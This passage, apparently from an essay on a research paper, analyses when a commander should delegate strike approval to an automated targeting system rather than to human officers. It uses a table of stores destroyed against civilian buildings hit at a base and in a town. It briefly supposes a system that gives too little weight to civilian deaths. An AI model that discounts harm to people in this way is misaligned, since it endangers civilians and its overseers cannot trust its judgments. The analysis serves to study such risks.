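| Effect of delegating | 315 more stores, 4 more civilian buildings | 70 more stores, 32 more civilian buildings |

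Delegation destroys about 79 extra stores for every extra civilian building hit at the base, but only about two in the town. If the commander thinks that hitting one civilian building is as bad as leaving ten stores standing, he should use the system at the base and keep the officer in the town. Weighing buildings against stores is a crude way to value lives, but any decision to delegate involves some such comparison.

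If the commander has to choose one policy for both places, the totals slightly favour the system, with 385 more stores for 36 more civilian buildings, or nearly 11 to one. An average like this could lead an army to use the system everywhere, even though 32 of the 36 buildings are in the town, where the commander should not have used it by his own standard.

A battlefield commander would not know most of the numbers in the table. He would not know how many of the candidate buildings were civilian, since the review is meant to find that out. The system's error rates would come from tests elsewhere, perhaps in better weather or against an enemy who stored ammunition differently. He might not have measured his own officers' error rates, and the system's makers might not be able to tell him how it weighs striking the wrong building against missing an ammunition store.

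The paper suggests that a principal could learn by repeatedly choosing whether to delegate and seeing the results. It concedes that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, and a commander may never find out whether a strike was right.

Someone deciding whether to use a system for one task does not need to know why it makes errors. If it approves strikes on 40 civilian buildings in a town, they count equally against it whether it misidentified the buildings or gave too little weight to the people inside. The reason matters when deciding whether to trust the system with other tasks. A system that confuses seed with ammunition may still be good at choosing which bridge to spare, but one that gives little weight to civilian deaths will probably choose badly there too.
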